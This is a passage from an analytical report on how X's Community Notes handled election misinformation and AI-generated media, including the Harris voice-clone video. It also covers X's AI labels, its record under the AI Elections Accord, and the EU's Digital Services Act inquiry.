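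That is the most likely explanation, but DiResta inferred it from the notes' final statuses and did not analyse how individual contributors voted. DiResta also raised the possibility that a note's raters come from the people who saw the post and may not be diverse enough to satisfy the bridging algorithm. DiResta chose the case after the notes had failed, so it shows that an easy correction can stall but not how often.

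Contributors can also organise to vote down notes, including those already displayed, because a note can lose its helpful status as new ratings come in. Indicator documented this in the 2024 UK general election. Five accounts marked as unhelpful 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts from Conservative politicians and party accounts, and an unusually high share of those notes disappeared. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and some of the accounts' objections were correct.

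In the United States, the evidence is mostly of influencers asking followers to vote down notes. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the commentator Jackson Hinkle did this 24 times in 2024 for notes on his own posts. Half of those posts no longer had a visible note, although the researchers couldn't be sure why. They found no strong evidence of effective foreign manipulation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) described similar appeals on Telegram. In March 2025, a channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that had reached helpful status in about three hours. The note, which was about Jacqueline Kennedy and not an election, lost that status about a day later.

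Deadlock doesn't require coordination, however. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations of the algorithm with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Polarisation and bias among honest raters were enough to suppress most helpful notes. Deliberate saboteurs could break the system if they made up 20% of raters, even when everyone else was unbiased, and polarisation made this easier. The simulations can't show what actually happened on X, but the American cases fit ordinary partisan rating better than an organised campaign. Neither CCDH nor the Post reported how many notes had appeared and then vanished, a figure that would help measure organised down-rating.

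AI has made notes easier to write but has not solved this problem. AI accounts wrote 13 of the Los Angeles notes. DiResta later built an AI note writer for the midterms and reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that well-supported corrections on intensely partisan subjects often still failed to appear.

The main count from those midterms is by NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. NewsGuard said that Community Notes had "failed to flag 93.1% of false claims", according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), but the percentage refers to posts. Only 13 posts in its sample carried a note, which implies a sample of about 188. Counted by claim, the failure rate was 85%, since posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims had no notes, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93%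 of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reported. NewsGuard published its count on 21 October 2026, so it misses the final two weeks of the campaign and the vote. The display rate for posts, 6.9%, is nearly the same as the 7% in CCDH's sample two years earlier, but the two groups chose their posts differently, so the match doesn't prove that nothing had changed.

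## AI-generated election media on X and the terms of the accord

Community Notes may handle AI fakes more easily than claims about immigrants or voting machines, because raters who disagree about politics can still agree on whether a recording is genuine. Data from X gives some support to this, mainly for video. But raters also have to agree that a fake needs a note, and they did not agree on this for a clone of Kamala Harris's voice that got more than 136 million views on X in 2024.

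### The Harris voice clone

On 26 July 2024 Musk shared a video that combined visuals from Harris's real campaign launch ad with an AI imitation of her voice. The voice called Harris a "diversity hire" and said she didn't know the first thing about running the country. The video kept the "Harris for President" branding and included some genuine clips of her.

Chris Kohls, a YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, created the video and had labelled it a parody on both YouTube and X, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. Musk shared it without that label, writing only "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji. Two days later, Musk clarified that the video was satire and pinned Kohls's post to his profile, but people who saw only his first post would have missed this.

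Contributors proposed at least 25 notes saying the video was not authentic. In another 24, they argued that the post needed no context, often because it was clearly satire, according to the Post analysis reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. None of these notes was showing on 30 October, six days before the election, when the post had 136.6 million views and 243,000 reposts.

Judging by what they wrote, contributors seem to have disagreed more about satire than about whether the voice was real, though the Post didn't report how they rated the notes. Kohls confirmed that he had used AI, and two experts who examined the audio for the Associated Press agreed, but that did not settle whether the post needed a note. Some contributors may simply have rated the notes along party lines, especially since Musk had endorsed Donald Trump earlier that month.

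Kohls argued that the video was obviously a parody with or without a label. The script supports this view, since a candidate wouldn't call herself a diversity hire in her own ad. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, also thought most people wouldn't believe it was Harris, though he said the words were more powerful in her voice. Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought most people would believe it was real. Neither Farid nor Weissman cited evidence of how viewers had reacted.

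Parody is a good reason not to remove the video, but a weaker reason not to add a note. A note could have said that the voice was AI-generated and that the creator had labelled the video a parody. This would have left the joke intact and restored the information missing from Musk's post. Satirists could fairly object that notes limit how far their work spreads, since Chuai and colleagues found that posts were reposted much less after a note appeared. That seems a small drawback for a video that imitates a candidate during a campaign.

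It is less clear whether Musk broke X's own rules, because their exemption for satire depends on how badly it confuses viewers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation* (2024) argued that he had "ostensibly" broken the policy by not disclosing the AI audio or labelling the parody. That is plausible, but the exemption may have applied if Farid was right about how viewers would react.

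Seven weeks earlier, Fernández had promised labels for debunked deepfakes, but ABC News reported that Musk's post had no label marking it as manipulated. Most viewers saw the video through Musk's post, which did not identify it as parody. This weakens any argument by X that a declared parody needs no debunking.

### How notes handle AI-generated media

AI-generated images were common in election posts on X. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied posts about the US election from July to September 2024. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each of 2.46 million images was AI-generated and got a usable answer for about 90%. GPT-4o labeled 12.33% of those, or roughly 275,000 images, as AI-generated. A separate detector labeled 1.37% of the posts' texts as AI-generated.

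The 12% figure is approximate. The researchers tested GPT-4o on equal numbers of AI and ordinary images, and it did well, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines how many AI images it caught with how often its "yes" answers were right). Ordinary images far outnumbered AI ones in the election data, so even a low rate of false alarms would inflate the total. For example, if the model caught 96% of AI images and flagged 4% of ordinary ones, a measured share of 12.33% would correspond to a true share of about 9%.

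The study also measured whether images were AI-generated, not whether they deceived anyone. An obviously artificial picture of a candidate riding a lion counted the same as a convincing fake. The study didn't analyse audio or video, so it can't show how common voice clones were. About 10% of users who spread images were responsible for 80% of the AI-generated ones, which suggests that X could have found many of these images by checking a fairly small number of accounts.

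*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) instead examined posts that already had a helpful note. The sample contained 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. Using a language model to analyze the notes, the researchers identified 6,024 posts, or 7.33%, that involved AI-generated content. The sample covered all subjects, and only about 39% of the AI posts, or roughly 2,300 worldwide over two years, were political. After adjusting for differences in content and accounts, the researchers found that AI posts got 12% more views and 16% more reposts than other misleading posts.

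This sample can't reveal how many fakes the notes missed, because a post enters it only after a note succeeds. Musk's Harris post would not qualify unless a note was later approved. The 7.33% is also compatible with very different situations on X:

| If notes reach AI fakes... | AI's share of all misleading posts would be |
|---|---|
| Twice as often as other falsehoods | About 4% |
| Equally often | About 7% |
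| Half as often | About 14% |

Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledged that contributors probably miss some AI fakes, which could also affect their comparison of how believable the posts were. A language model rated 77% of the AI posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others. AI fakes may really be less convincing, or contributors may find it easier to agree on notes for the obvious ones.

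*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides a better comparison because it includes posts whose notes never appeared. It covers about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or video from January 2021 to January 2026, and classifies the media as AI-generated, edited or miscaptioned (genuine media with a misleading description). The data also covers all subjects, not just elections.

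| Type of media | Median hours until the first proposed note | Share of posts where a note reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Edited images | 8.5 | 0.304 |
| AI-generated images | 11.7 | 0.305 |
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 | 0.295 |
| Edited video | 9.8 | 0.299 |
| AI-generated video | 11.3 | 0.362 |

AI-generated video clearly does better at reaching a verdict, while AI-generated images do no better than edited ones. The paper describes AI content as reaching consensus more quickly once flagged, but this refers to the number of notes, not hours. AI video needed an average of 1.26 notes to get a verdict, compared with 1.41 for miscaptioned video.

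The slow start matters because Chuai and colleagues found that posts that receive notes get many of their reposts in the first few hours. If AI fakes spread at a similar pace, most of their early sharing is over before anyone drafts a correction.

Notes with a verdict of "not helpful" are not shown to the public. Among notes that apparently reached a verdict, 81.4% of those on AI video were helpful, compared with 71.1% of those on miscaptioned video. Multiplying these shares by the verdict rates suggests that roughly 29% of AI videos with a proposed note had one displayed, compared with 21% of miscaptioned videos. The estimate is crude because it applies a rate for notes to posts, but it suggests that proposed notes are displayed somewhat more often on AI videos, though still not on most of them.

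Chrysidis and colleagues suggested that visible flaws in AI media and links to verification tools help raters agree. That advantage may not last, since they also found that automated detectors became worse at recognising AI images as generators improved. Contributors often cite chatbots such as Grok as evidence, so raters could agree on a wrong answer if the chatbot is mistaken.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to the 2024 elections. Notes on AI video rose sharply after the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 in autumn 2025, so the video results partly reflect the period after those elections. The Harris case suggests that politics can block a note even when nobody seriously disputes that AI was involved.

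### When X's AI labels arrived

In early March 2026, more than a year after the accord's term ended, X released the user label it had been working on at the time of Fernández's June 2024 letter. *X Rolls Out “Made with AI” Label for Content Creators* (Ngugi, 2026) described the label as a requirement, but *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) described it as optional. Before the rollout, Social Media Today reported that X put watermarks on Grok's images and videos but did not require users to disclose AI content in their posts.

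Within weeks, by 24 March, X was automatically detecting and labeling some AI-generated or AI-edited images, according to *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026). That month X also began suspending users from its revenue-sharing program for 90 days if they posted undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict. X said it would identify these videos through Community Notes, metadata and other signals, according to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026). The rule did not cover election deepfakes.

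X was still developing its labels in November 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that new versions would explain how a post used AI and why X had flagged it. Michael O'Herlihy, X's head of brand safety, said X had come to rely more on automated tagging because it was much faster.

Other signatories had similar tools in 2024. In September, Meta wrote in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company* that it had been labelling images from other companies' AI generators since May, using signals shared across the industry, and had given users a way to disclose AI content. YouTube required creators to disclose realistic AI content, and LinkedIn labelled images and videos that carried a standard record of their origin. These accounts come from the companies themselves and don't include how many fakes the tools caught, but they show that X could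 have offered basic labels before the US election.

### X's conduct and the accord

X can argue most strongly that it met the commitment to address deceptive content, because the accord allowed it to add notes instead of removing content. Notes also fit the commitment to support public awareness, for which the AI Elections Accord's *The Commitments* mentions tools that give users "useful context about the content they see online".

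X's record on detection is harder to defend. Most users were not Community Notes contributors, and a proposed note did not oblige X to do anything, which weakens any argument X could make that proposing notes was the kind of reporting the accord suggests. The accord also commits platforms to address only the fakes they "detect", so a platform that does less to find fakes has fewer to address. X could reasonably say that automated detectors make mistakes, but that doesn't explain its delay in letting users label their own posts, which requires no detector.

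Contributors did identify the fake in the Harris case, but the rating system never made their notes public. The case shows that having a tool for adding context doesn't ensure that context is added. It doesn't prove a breach, because X can point to the accord's protection for satire.

The main outside assessment of the signatories is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, examined companies' replies to Warner, their September 2024 updates for the accord's website, and their responses to its own request that December. X replied only to Warner, so the center's scores for X rest entirely on Fernández's letter.

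| Commitment | X's score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to reduce risk | Not met | Not addressed |
| Assess AI models | Not met | Not addressed |
| Detect deceptive content | Partly met | No detection technology described |
| Address deceptive content | Met | Published policies and Community Notes |
| Cooperate across the industry | Not met | Not addressed |
| Be transparent with the public | Partly met | Open notes system, but nothing specific to AI election content |
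| Engage with outside experts | Partly met | Work with election officials, but little on civil society |
| Support public awareness | Partly met | Community Notes, but no education campaigns |

The Brennan Center accepted companies' claims without verifying them, so "met" means only that X described suitable measures, not that they worked. The letter also predates the Harris video and the final five months of the US campaign. The center was harsh in marking technology as "not addressed", because Fernández did mention plans for AI labels and detection, though X did not deliver the labels until 2026.

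X's failure to report again is a clearer shortcoming, since transparency was one of the accord's commitments. It was not unusual, as fewer than half of the 27 signatories filed a September update, but Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded on all three occasions. Signatories could easily leave such gaps because the accord required no progress reports or independent audits. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) criticised the accord's "overall lack of concrete benchmarks for progress".

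### The European Commission's inquiry

Unlike the accord, the EU's Digital Services Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine companies that break it. In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation of X, which covered, among other things, whether Community Notes was effective against information manipulation. The Commission appears not to have decided that question by early December 2026.

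The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including its misleading blue checkmarks. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the law (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X is challenging the fine in court, and the US government backed that challenge in September 2026 (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission is also investigating X over sexualised images that users made with Grok. Vergnolle (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026) treats that case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its rules.
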